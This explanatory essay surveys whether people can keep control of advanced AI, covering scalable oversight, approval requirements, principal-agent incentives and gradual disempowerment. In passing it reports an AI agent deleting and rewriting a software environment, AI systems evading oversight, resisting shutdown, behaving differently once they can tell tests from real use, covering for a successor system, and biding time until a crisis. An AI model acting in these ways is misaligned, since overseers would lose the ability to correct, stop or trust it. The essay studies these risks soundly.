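# Can people keep control of advanced AI without halting its progress or enhancing themselves?

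## What the question asks and why it arises

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems become more capable every year, while the mental abilities of the people who build and use them stay roughly the same. This difference mattered little while AI handled only narrow tasks, but it matters a good deal if AI comes to exceed people at most mental work, because companies, armies and governments would then rely on systems whose reasoning nobody in charge could follow. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes AI from nuclear power, cars and plastics by the fear that it may end the era of human control on Earth. By November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies had taken up the subject, and Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, found that the argument confused the question of whether machines should govern people with the question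 of whether they should do more of people's work and make more decisions on their own.

The question assumes that AI progress continues and that people do not enhance themselves to keep up. This rules out two obvious ways to keep control: stopping at systems people already know how to manage, and trying to raise human abilities along with those of the machines. Both have serious defenders, some of whom argue that there is no other way.

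### What it means to be in control

Human control here means people's ability to decide what AI systems and the institutions using them do, and to reverse those decisions. A government that freely puts an AI system in charge of its power grid has therefore lost control of the grid if it cannot later reverse that decision.

Much of the literature means something narrower by loss of control. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, discusses it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, for instance because they have become able to evade oversight (the checking of what a system does, with the power to correct or stop it). Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, instead define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and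 reliably achieve them, provided the goals are not a foregone conclusion. So nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, or a fair lottery, which nobody can reliably win. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, if AI-generated fake evidence floods the courts, judges can no longer reliably establish the facts.

Control can hold or fail at three levels:

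- **One system.** The people who run it can direct it. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power* lists five things this takes: people can comprehend the system, change its goals, set bounds to its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.
- **The institutions that use AI.** Boards, voters, ministers and courts can change what a company or a state does with its systems. A board that approves one AI-written strategy after another may lose this without noticing, since the company's stated aims can drift from what its members value although no single decision looks wrong.
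- **The long-run future.** People together can still change where society is going, including how far it depends on AI.

Losing control of one AI system need not affect humanity's future. Chin and colleagues describe an incident in December 2025 in which Kiro, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), deleted and rewrote an entire software environment at Amazon's cloud business. The resulting outage lasted more than 13 hours.

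The opposite case is harder to spot. Suppose every bank in a country lets an AI system decide who gets a loan. Each system follows its bank's instructions, and a manager at each bank can overrule it or switch it off. Thirty years later, no bank employs anyone who can judge a loan, and the firms that borrow have arranged their business around what gets them loans from these systems. A bank that went back to human judgment would lose its customers, and a government that ordered all the banks to go back at once would halt lending. People still control each system, but they have lost control of the long-run future because the consequences of switching the systems off would be too severe.

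*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a general pattern in which consequential authority passes to AI, people's real influence wears away, and eventually no realistic means of restoring it remains. This can happen while people survive and even prosper. According to the paper, delegation, which means giving AI a bounded task while keeping the power to take it back, does not lead there by itself as long as people retain effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The banks in the example lost their replacement options even though they kept their decision rights. When people lose influence this way, through many separate replacements and without any AI revolting, it is often called gradual disempowerment.

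### What counts as halting, and what counts as enhancement

"Without halting progress" sounds like a clear condition until one asks what would break it. The possible policies form a scale.

| Policy | What happens to the most capable AI | Does progress go on? |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Developers build stronger systems as fast as money and hardware allow | Yes |
| Pacing | Developers carry on, with delays or safety conditions along the way | Yes, more slowly |
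| Capability ceiling | States agree on a limit to how capable AI may become, and may raise it later | Only below the limit |
| Long delay | Nobody builds stronger systems for years or decades | Not during the delay |
| Permanent ban | Nobody ever builds them | No |

Full speed and pacing clearly meet the condition that progress not halt, and a permanent ban clearly breaks it. People disagree about a ceiling on AI capability because they mean different things by progress. The essay Keep the Future Human would allow "Tool" AI, which may be quite general and powerful so long as it stays under guaranteed human control. Its builders could combine components that people can monitor, none of them close to matching the full range of human abilities. Someone who mainly wants new medicines and cheaper software could see this as continued progress, while someone who wants machines far cleverer than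 any person would see a halt. Two people may therefore favour the same treaty and still disagree about whether it shows that people can keep control without halting AI. They may also disagree about a long delay, since thirty years without stronger systems would be a halt to those living through it but a pause to anyone thinking in centuries.

Enhancement means raising human mental ability itself, through brain interfaces, drugs, genetic selection or editing, or copying minds into computers. Ordinary tools and AI assistants do not count. If they did, anyone who uses a laptop would already be enhanced, and the question's second condition could not be met. Tools also differ from enhancement in what remains when they are taken away, since an AI assistant can improve a person's output while lowering the person's own ability. Chin and colleagues report three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues,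 who gave some participants an AI assistant for fraction problems and reading passages and then withdrew it without warning. In the fraction task, these participants then solved 57% of the test problems, against 73% for people who had never had the assistant.

That result comes from school exercises and a sudden withdrawal, so it does not show that every use of AI weakens people. In a study that Chin and colleagues also discuss, management consultants who gave AI selected subtasks but made the judgments themselves improved in their own field, while those who handed over the analysis and its evaluation gained no new skills. People can also lose a skill without losing control. For example, few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but matches have made them better at lighting fires.

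### The basic argument

The worry about control rests on a short argument:

1. The abilities of AI systems keep rising.
2. The abilities of unenhanced people do not.
3. To control something, people need some understanding of what it is doing, early enough to act on it.
4. So as AI systems pull ahead, people understand less of what the systems do, and control weakens unless something makes up for the lost understanding.

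The claim about rising machine ability has a mild form, in which AI goes on improving, and a strong form, in which it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. In the strong form, this happens through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human help. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), many people expect this to be fast because research would no longer wait for human experts, and because AI might ease shortages of computing power by designing better chips. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that technical progress will become so fast that "unenhanced human intelligence will be unable to follow it" (quoted in *The human biological advantage over AI*, 2025).

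Opacity and speed both make advanced AI hard to understand. Müller points out that when a system has learned from data, even an expert typically does not know what pattern it found or how it found it. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power* illustrates the problem of speed with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the company, so that a year of the firm's business passes in about a week of the executive's life. Even a loyal staff would be hard to direct at that pace. However, real executives and ministers already direct organisations that they understand only in outline, which weakens the comparison. The whole argument depends on how much understanding people need for control, which the word "some" in the third step leaves open.

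Sienicki and Sienicki put the argument in symbols. Let C_AI(t) stand for the consequential capabilities of AI at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. The capability-control gap is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

and it widens whenever the first quantity grows faster than the second. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand. A widening gap may still leave a safe margin, and a constant gap may already be dangerous. The useful part is the second term. It covers a whole society's means of control, which can grow even if no individual becomes any cleverer. Fixed human ability therefore does not settle the matter, and the dispute moves to whether C_control can keep up.

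Alignment might help people keep control of AI as it advances. An AI system is aligned when its goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. People don't need to understand an aligned system as closely, but they still need a way to find out whether it is aligned and to correct it if it is not, so alignment cannot simply replace control.

Another candidate is AI itself, with some systems helping people to check others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) gives a reason for caution: people can control AI only if they keep abilities that do not depend on it. In its mathematical model, independence from AI is a slight disadvantage in ordinary times and helps only when AI fails. If AI fails with probability p_F in each of its own generations, and there are M of those per human generation, the chance of at least one failure per human generation is 1 − (1 −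 p_F)^M. With p_F at 1%, this is about 10% for ten AI generations and 63% for a hundred. Frequent failures keep independence useful, but when AI runs reliably for a long time, independence declines, and so does people's ability to restrain AI. The model concerns natural selection among humans, so it does not show how fast skills fade within a career, though people have a similar incentive to stop practising for breakdowns that never come.

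Mathematicians made most of this argument before anyone could build the machines. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, added the point about understanding. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people can in principle criticise what a machine does, but that their criticism may come long after it is relevant. This can happen simply because the machine is fast, even if it is no cleverer than its owner. Wiener compared an owner who lacks timely information, and so does not know when to switch the machine off, to a patient who falls over because their nerves do not signal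 where their limbs are, although their muscles work. The article also warned that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was more hopeful, and began by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In the best-known paragraph, reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good argued that a machine surpassing every human at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Writers who quote the passage usually omit that proviso, as Gizmodo notes, but it matters because it means people would rely on the machine itself for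 the understanding they lack.

The main answers to the question dispute different parts of the argument. People who expect control to last accept that machines will pull ahead but think something can make up for it. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) also denies that advanced AI must be opaque. It argues that people could choose how closely to guide AI's self-improvement if developers built it on structured representations, though this would be a different kind of AI from the learning systems now in use. Those who would stop or cap AI accept the reasoning but don't take rising machine ability as given, while advocates of enhancement think human ability can rise too. Those who fear competition deny that understanding is enough, because rivalry can push people out of decisions even when every system is intelligible and obedient, as with the banks. Those who would deliberately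 hand authority to AI accept that control will weaken but reject the argument's unstated assumption that people ought to keep it. Another group, whose view Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, doubts the strong form of the first step and expects AI to take over many tasks without overturning the economic and political order.

Nobody has built a superintelligence as of December 2026, but Chin and colleagues document AI systems that already drive cars, change software on their own authority and advise military commanders. Castro describes an industry racing toward still greater autonomy. Teslo, who moved to San Francisco in October, reports in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that many people there discussed recursive self-improvement as perhaps a few months away, and some expected it sooner. One person building AI at a large laboratory told Teslo that nobody can now stop superintelligence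 from arriving. Such conversations are better evidence of what AI builders expect than of when either will happen. Marshall, writing on 1 December in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (2026), sees the world approaching a point where key decisions across global society could pass from people to machines.

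## The case that people can stay in control as AI advances

Some people who expect control to last argue that developers can build a very capable system that still accepts direction, and can use systems they already trust to check new ones. Others argue that companies and governments might direct AI in much the same way that patients, voters and shareholders already direct people who know much more than they do. The second argument requires the first to be at least roughly right, because a board cannot direct a system that ignores its instructions.

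Reece (2025), a software developer, quoted a post in which OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, said its technical aim was for people to express their intent clearly and supervise AI effectively even as its abilities "scale beyond human capabilities". Reece was uneasy about AI surpassing human abilities, and thought the biggest concern was probably AI agents that run unsupervised and do tasks people do not know how to do.

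### Intelligence and goals

A system's capability is distinct from its goals. A chess program that improves from beginner to world champion still has only the goal of winning at chess. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If so, a very intelligent system can have the goal of doing what its operators ask and accepting their corrections.

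This shows that an obedient superintelligence is possible, but not that anyone knows how to build one. People who fear AI use the same thesis to argue that a brilliant machine could have a worthless or murderous aim. A system with almost any aim, even an ordinary one, also has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot achieve that aim once it is off. Developers therefore have to train a system to accept correction even when it calculates that the correction is a mistake.

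Wiener thought that a machine could not be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. An optimist can agree but argue that control requires much less than complete subservience. A good assistant refuses to forge a signature and questions an order that looks like a mistake. The employer is still in charge as long as the assistant does not lie about what it has done or obstruct its own dismissal.

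### How trusted AI could check the next AI

To find out whether a system really does accept direction, researchers look to scalable oversight, their term for methods by which people, with help from AI, supervise systems more capable than themselves. The hope is to climb in small steps:

1. People check an early system, A1, by themselves. A1 is weak enough for experts to read its work and catch it out if it deceives them. This step holds only if A1 behaves in real use as it does in their tests.
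2. A1 helps people check A2, which is somewhat more capable. A1 reads everything A2 produces, breaks long answers into pieces that a person can judge, and points out errors and signs of deceit. For this to work, finding a flaw must be easier than hiding one, at least across a gap of this size, and A1 must report what it finds instead of covering for A2.
3. People decide whether to trust A2. They have to understand A1's objections well enough to tell a sound one from a spurious one. They must also be willing to reject A2 after spending a great deal of money on it.
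4. A2 takes over A1's job and helps people check A3, and so on upwards. Each round of checks has to finish before the next system is in use.

The second step has some support from ordinary experience. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant but can take years to recover them from the product, so anyone with a computer can check an answer that few could have found. A client who could never design a bridge can hire another engineer to recalculate the loads. The step looks weaker for a plan to reform a pension system, where a flaw may take thirty years to appear. Experiments are needed to find out how much more capable an AI can be than its checker before the checks stop working.

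If each new generation of AI is trustworthy with probability p, and one bad generation spoils all the later ones, then the chance that n generations in a row are trustworthy is p^n. Over twenty generations, that is 36% when p is 95% and 82% when p is 99%. People can improve these odds by checking each generation. If their checks catch a fraction d of the bad generations, and developers retrain those before going further, the chance of a bad one slipping through falls to roughly (1 − p)(1 − d) per generation. With p at 95% and d at 90%, the chance of getting through twenty generations without a bad one slipping through is about 90%.

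These figures are invented, and the calculation's weakest assumption is that failures are independent. If developers train every generation by the same method, A1 may share A2's blind spot and miss the flaw that matters. Smaller steps make each check easier but lengthen the chain. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, calls for smarter AI and also for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would keep the most capable AI in the chain from getting too far ahead of the people at the start of it.

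If the chain holds, people can set a system's aims and judge its results without following each step of its work. For example, a health ministry that asks for a malaria drug can judge a candidate by whether patients in a trial recover, even if nobody at the ministry follows the chemistry. This works only if the ministry asked for the right thing and the results appear in time and are hard to fake. In a new situation, even a very capable system would still have to ask people what they want, because that is partly for them to decide and it changes.

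### Approval before action

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder Schulman (2023) assumed that all this works and the most powerful systems do basically what people intend, but he still found the future unsettling. If AI outperforms people at basically all jobs, companies will have strong economic reasons to let it make more decisions, and eventually to let it run whole firms. Such firms could operate much faster than ones run by people, because AI thinks faster and is easier to manage, as it does not need the same kinds of motivation and pay. Schulman thought armies and governments might face the same pressures.

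Schulman considered a pause in development, or a ban on risky kinds of training such as teaching systems to pursue goals over long periods, and found both flawed. In the talk, Schulman proposed a "leash" that the AI system itself would enforce. The system would have to get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing an employee. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its pros and cons, not just click "OK", so the system might first have to teach them the background and even quiz them.

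Schulman's plan addresses the worry that people will understand too late, because the AI doesn't act until somebody understands the action, however fast it could have gone. Developers could also start now, since an assistant that asks before spending money or handing over a password protects its user from fraud today. Schulman thought current alignment methods could make the plan work, though not easily.

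Schulman called the idea "deeply flawed" for two reasons. Approval slows things down, so there will be a lot of pressure to drop it. Schulman thought the more serious problem was that regulators would be pressured to stop AI from doing things it ought to do. Schulman's example was the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. If every occupation won similar protection, many of the benefits of AI would be lost.

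The leash has two further difficulties. The system requesting approval also teaches the lesson and writes the quiz, so a biased system could pass its bias on to the person who is supposed to catch it. A separate trusted system could check the lesson, so the leash depends on the chain of supervision for this check. The second difficulty is the threshold for calling an action consequential. In the example of the banks that let AI decide on loans, hardly any single loan would meet that threshold, yet together the loans reshaped the economy. A leash on individual actions would need a companion rule for policies made up of many small actions.

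### Ball's case against inevitability

Schulman treated the pressure to remove people as something to resist. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, questions whether that pressure has to succeed. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), adapted from a lecture given at Harvard in October, presents his personal view, not OpenAI's. The title refers to the AI industry's belief that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society and will increasingly run its companies and governing bodies.

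The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports Ball's view that people in the industry expect this outcome because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. Ball thinks they have overestimated how quickly AI displaces people. If they had been told about today's systems five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment and a far greater loss of human power than has occurred. Ball also thinks the industry lacks a positive vision of future institutions. He suggests that people could use AI to extend their own abilities and become "not a transhuman, but a man expanded". Ball is an unusually clear example of someone who wants neither to halt AI nor to enhance humans.

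The argument from jobs is suggestive at best. It compares the present with a forecast that Ball imagines the believers making, and AI could still replace workers completely after a slow start. Employment is also a poor measure of control, since a manager can keep a job while approving whatever the software recommends. Ball says it would count against the view if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, in which case "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window."

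In August, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) set out a list of principles for keeping people in control. Human political, social and economic institutions should keep the leading role in world affairs, even if they change in ways that would seem alien now. People should keep their autonomy in using AI, even where this reduces security or economic growth. When an AI system takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders' safety or property, the action must be traceable to a responsible person or an organisation that people control. Ball calls this bounded legibility. The requirement is limited to protect privacy, because Ball wants people to remain free to use AI anonymously in many settings.

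When an AI's action can be traced to a person, the law can hold that person responsible, which gives them a reason to be careful. Traceability does not ensure that the person understood the action or could have stopped it, so it would work better alongside something like Schulman's leash.

Ball's larger remedy is a balance of power. The founders of the United States set centres of power against one another rather than scattering power as widely as possible, and Ball would do the same with AI so that no company or small group can dominate the rest. Ball rejects extreme decentralisation because a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm millions is also badly balanced. But a balance among institutions that use AI does not by itself keep people in charge of them, since each institution could check its rivals while its own members lost their say in how it is run.

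### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating control as a contest of intelligence. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should stay in control of, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

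Narayanan and Kapoor base much of their confidence on how slowly technologies spread. They separate invention (new methods, such as large language models) from innovation (products that use those methods) and adoption (decisions to use the products). Each has its own speed limits, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. A laboratory may release a better model every few months, but a hospital still decides whether to let it prescribe drugs, and can first see how it performs elsewhere. They foresee people and organisations holding most of the control, with controlling AI making up a growing share of people's work.

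So people need not match AI's intelligence to control it. Power station operators use gauges, safety limits and circuit breakers to control turbines that are much stronger than they are. Software engineers restrict which files a program may change, log what it does, and keep a way to undo it. Such measures let people control a more capable machine as long as it cannot get around them. Unlike a turbine, a superintelligence might look for a way to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is an incoherent idea, and they also reject the prospect of a sudden leap in capability. Their case is therefore strongest against the mild form of the worry, in which AI keeps improving. They present their forecast as the median outcome and do not claim to know what would come after it.

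Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan updated this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, which their new research organisation, STABL, will measure among other things. But they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them. Since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they would rely less on perfecting each model and more on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from failures.

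Their medical example shows a tension. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether computer simulation and better regulation could shorten the trials, which could save many lives. But trials are also how people who do not understand the chemistry find out whether a drug works. Bottlenecks like this give people time to decide, so a society that removes them has to make sure that people still make the decisions.

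Kapoor and colleagues also report a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This gives people a role for now, because AI is strongest where they can most easily check its work. But the gap may close. While it lasts, it also weakens the chain of supervision, because judging whether a more capable system is trustworthy is an open-ended task, and the AI helpers people most need for it may be least reliable at it.

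### Directing those who know more

Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, argues that most people already live in a world where others understand what they do not. He was replying to the columnist Ezra Klein, who in October 2026 imagined AI getting so far ahead that people would barely understand the world they live in. In Fondacaro's view, the institutions and markets that AI enters matter more than how clever it becomes.

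Economists study such relationships as a problem of principals, who delegate, and agents, who act for them and usually know more. Suppose an agent can gain B by cheating, the principal detects cheating with probability q, and the agent then loses L. The agent has a reason to stay honest when

q × L > B.

A patient cannot follow an operation, but a surgeon who harms patients may lose their licence, income and reputation, which makes L large. Other surgeons can examine the result, which raises q. Neither safeguard carries over easily to AI. AI does not need pay in the way people do, which Schulman mentioned as making it easier to manage, but this also means its employer cannot use loss of pay as a penalty. When the agent is better than every human expert, only another AI system can give a useful second opinion, so q depends on the chain of supervision.

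Alignment works on B instead, since a system that shares its principal's goals has nothing to gain by cheating. Developers have advantages over an AI system that no employer has ever had over a surgeon. They can shape its goals in training, test it in thousands of invented situations, study its internal workings and go back to an earlier version. However, the invented situations lose much of their value if the system can tell them from real ones.

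Shareholders are in a similar position to patients, but with more formal powers. Few of them could run the company they own. They elect directors who can dismiss the managers, outside auditors check the accounts, courts enforce the managers' duties, and a disappointed shareholder can sell. Owners could keep all these powers over a firm that AI manages. But dismissal is a serious threat only if another competent manager is available who does not share the last one's faults. If the only replacements are copies of the same system, or systems that learned from it, replacing the manager may change little. The comparison therefore supports having several independent suppliers of AI, and auditors who do not get their tools from the firm they audit.

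Voters have less control over civil servants than owners have over managers, because voters act through politicians who may depend on their officials for advice. Elections, courts and a free press help. It also helps that officials live under the rules they administer, send their children to the schools they run, and may refuse an illegal order. An AI system could also be trained to refuse illegal orders, but it would not have the same personal stake in how well the government works.

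Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this analogy leaves out the most important thing, which is that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part. Ball's August essay similarly argues that rulers have always needed soldiers and officials willing to serve, and taxpayers willing to pay. Ball warns that if machines can do the policing and data centres can supply the revenue, people may keep voting for representatives and still be on their way to losing power.

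The word "only" in that argument is open to challenge. Many states support pensioners long after they stop working, so people can keep a claim on a government that no longer needs their labour. But pensioners can vote, many have children who work, and most workers expect to grow old themselves. Nobody has seen whether such a claim would survive in a country where hardly anyone's work was needed.

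## The case that competition erodes control even when AI obeys

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if every AI system does what its operators ask, none seeks power, and AI improves steadily without a sudden leap. They think the loss could be permanent. It could even end in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a substantial share of the world's resources, and people without influence could not insist on that share.

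### Why institutions have served people

People steer institutions partly on purpose, through how they vote and what they buy, read and share. The rest of their influence comes from institutions needing them. Even a government that ignores an election result cannot collect income tax from people who have stopped working.

| Domain | How people steer it on purpose | Why it has needed them | What AI could replace |
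|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Buying, investing, founding companies | Work, and the spending that wages pay for | Employees, managers and eventually many customers |
| State | Voting, lawsuits, protest | Taxes, soldiers, police, officials | Most of the tax base, the army and the civil service |
| Culture | Choosing what to watch, teach and repeat | Writers, performers, teachers, audiences | Most writing and performing, and some friendships |

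David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, thinks being needed has protected people more than voting has. In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, he pointed out that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. On this view, Western governments have treated people well for two or three hundred years because free people with secure property produced the most growth.

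Duvenaud also cited the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of why Prussia began to educate its people in the 1700s. Armies with muskets were beating knights and poorly armed peasants, and musketeers needed some schooling. The Prussian elite disliked the idea but accepted it to avoid falling behind. If military competition helped give ordinary people power, it might take that power away once armies no longer need them.

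### How each replacement makes sense

Many economists doubt that people will run out of work. Even if AI is better at everything, people can specialise in whatever they do least badly and trade with the machines. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks that people would be too much trouble to employ. Suppose a person's work is worth v an hour to a company, supervising them and fixing their mistakes costs k an hour, and they need s an hour to live on. The company can offer them a living wage only if

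v − k ≥ s.

AI lowers v by doing the same work for less money, and it raises k because a person in the middle of a fast automated process delays the rest of it. Once k exceeds v, the company would not hire the person even for free. Duvenaud compares people in this position to twelve-year-olds, whom companies would not want to hire at a dollar an hour even if the law allowed it.

Competition can put people out of work even if nobody wants it to. If an AI surgeon makes fewer fatal mistakes, a hospital that keeps its human surgeons puts patients at risk, and its director will look reckless even to people who want human surgeons to keep their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who give in to such pressures to replace those who resist. Online video makers already face a mild version of this. Many would rather make long educational videos but produce clickbait because they would otherwise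 lose viewers. Giving each of them an obedient AI assistant would not solve the problem, since it might only make them better at clickbait.

The argument about culture is the least developed of the three, as Duvenaud's interviewer remarked. In the past, a group whose customs stopped it from feeding or defending itself tended to die out or copy its neighbours. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. When machines do the work, a society can adopt customs that are bad for people and still prosper.

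AI also produces culture and keeps people company. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, but so many users had grown attached to the model that the company kept supporting it. Duvenaud conceded that this was not disempowerment, because the users got what they wanted. But he thought it showed how people might come to campaign for AI to have more resources, or even rights.

A loss in one domain also makes it harder to repair a loss in another. Suppose voters who have lost their jobs want a law that reserves some work for people. The companies it would hurt have grown richer and can spend more on lobbying, and the government depends on the taxes they pay. If voters ask an AI system whether the law is a good idea, one of those companies will probably have made that system. The law could still pass, but the voters would have had a better chance before they lost their jobs.

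### A state that can do without its taxpayers

Suppose taxes on people's work and spending bring in 80% of a government's revenue. A month-long general strike would cost the government about 6.7% of its annual revenue (80% × 1/12), a loss it couldn't ignore. Twenty years later, AI companies do most of the work and their taxes bring in 95% of revenue, so only 5% depends on people's work. The same strike would now cost about 0.4%, even though the constitution still protects the right to strike.

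The figures are invented, but it is easy to see how a well-meaning government could get there:

1. It welcomes AI companies because their taxes pay for hospitals and pensions, and because they would otherwise go to a neighbouring country.
2. It spends less on universities, since a new data centre now adds more to the economy than a new class of graduates.
3. It automates the army and police, which saves lives and money and keeps up with rival states.
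4. It pays everyone a basic income. As this is now most people's only income, every group has a strong reason to campaign for a bigger share, and plenty of time to do it.
5. It restricts protest, because constant unrest makes the country hard to govern.

Elections continue throughout. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise that people will stay in charge, then find they have no workable way to slow automation.

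The fifth step, which may look like the weakest because a democratic government would face consequences for it, has some precedent in Duvenaud's view. He thinks governments already restrict people's movement when the consequences for them are small. He believes Canada ended its COVID lockdowns earlier than its health officials would have liked because the economy needed people back at work. In the summer of 2025, the province of New Brunswick banned walks in the woods to prevent fires but let industrial activity continue. Canadian truckers who opposed a vaccine rule also occupied the capital for weeks, and Duvenaud says that in future nobody will have a truck to do this with. These are one person's readings of events with several causes, and they illustrate the argument more than they support it.

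Oil states are a better test because their governments can raise a lot of money without much help from their citizens. Duvenaud's bad case is Saudi Arabia, where many people hold comfortable make-work jobs but have little room to oppose the ruler. His good case is Norway, where a strong democracy shared out the wealth. So a government that does not need its people's taxes may still treat them well, at least if it was democratic when the money arrived. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, teachers and soldiers, and a state that used AI in all these roles would depend much less on its people.

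Rivalry between states matters too, because a government at risk of attack has less to spare for its citizens. Duvenaud helped organise a workshop on whether any good and stable arrangement could exist after AI matches people at everything. One talk covered theory and evidence that competition between states limits what they can spend on welfare. Another presented a game-theory model in which two powers with no other rivals still spend a lot on welfare. The pressure may therefore depend on how many rivals there are.

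### Duvenaud's forecast

Duvenaud expects life to be good for the average person at first, because almost everything would get cheaper. The danger would come once the machine economy had doubled so many times that land or energy ran short. A family's acre might then look like a selfish waste of both. But he thinks a faster loss of control would most likely happen before then. For example, if robots do the fighting, a few people with administrator access to them could stage a coup without persuading any soldiers.

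Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. By "doom" he meant a world that has lost almost everything he values, even if people are still alive. The figure covers every route to that outcome, including a revolt by misaligned AI, so it is not an estimate for gradual disempowerment alone.

The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as doom. Duvenaud said it would fall to perhaps 5–10% if he were content for competition to replace people with other flourishing beings. Most of the estimate therefore depends on the beliefs that competition will probably win out over attempts to restrain it and that its winners will not preserve what people care about. Duvenaud said his intuitions about whether competition will win were very weak and that nobody should take his answer very seriously.

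### Earlier versions of the argument

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* in March 2019. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can easily measure over short periods. Trial and error can show what would persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expected more powerful AI to widen the gap between what people measure and what they want. Police forces might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors might own ever more valuable shares while their advisers fooled them into thinking they were changing the world. People would at first correct such problems by choosing better measures, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct. Meanwhile they would grow richer, so they might never all agree that something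 had gone wrong.

Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". In the same essay, he described going out "with a bang", in which training produces influence-seeking systems that behave well until a crisis gives them the chance to stop. He presented both as consequences of failing to make AI do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control even if developers succeed at this.

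Dan Hendrycks made an evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates it. Natural selection needs only variation, copies that resemble their originals, and some variants that spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions, since developers try many designs, build on the successful ones and drop the rest. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls a trait selfish if it expands AI's influence at people's expense, whatever the system intends. An AI that helps engineers build a smarter successor that is harder to understand is selfish in this sense, even if the engineers asked for its help.

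However, selection can also favour what is good for the selectors. People have bred dogs for thousands of years and mostly got dogs that suit people, because breeders decided which dogs had puppies. As long as people choose which AI systems to run, systems that please them will spread, as GPT-4o did. Duvenaud worries that the fewer decisions people make, the less their wishes will affect which systems survive. Researchers have since built formal models of selection among AI systems, which can show how quickly this might happen under given assumptions.

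These accounts also assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out. If progress stopped while companies and armies still needed people, much of the argument would fail. Anyone who asks whether people can keep control without halting AI has to accept this assumption, at least for the sake of argument.

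### Would AI warn people in time?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has studied how small groups might use AI to seize power, wrote *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* in reply to the paper. Davidson accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. He argues that if developers have solved alignment, the heads of the leading states and AI companies will have truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them if they are heading for disaster. These leaders are few and deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

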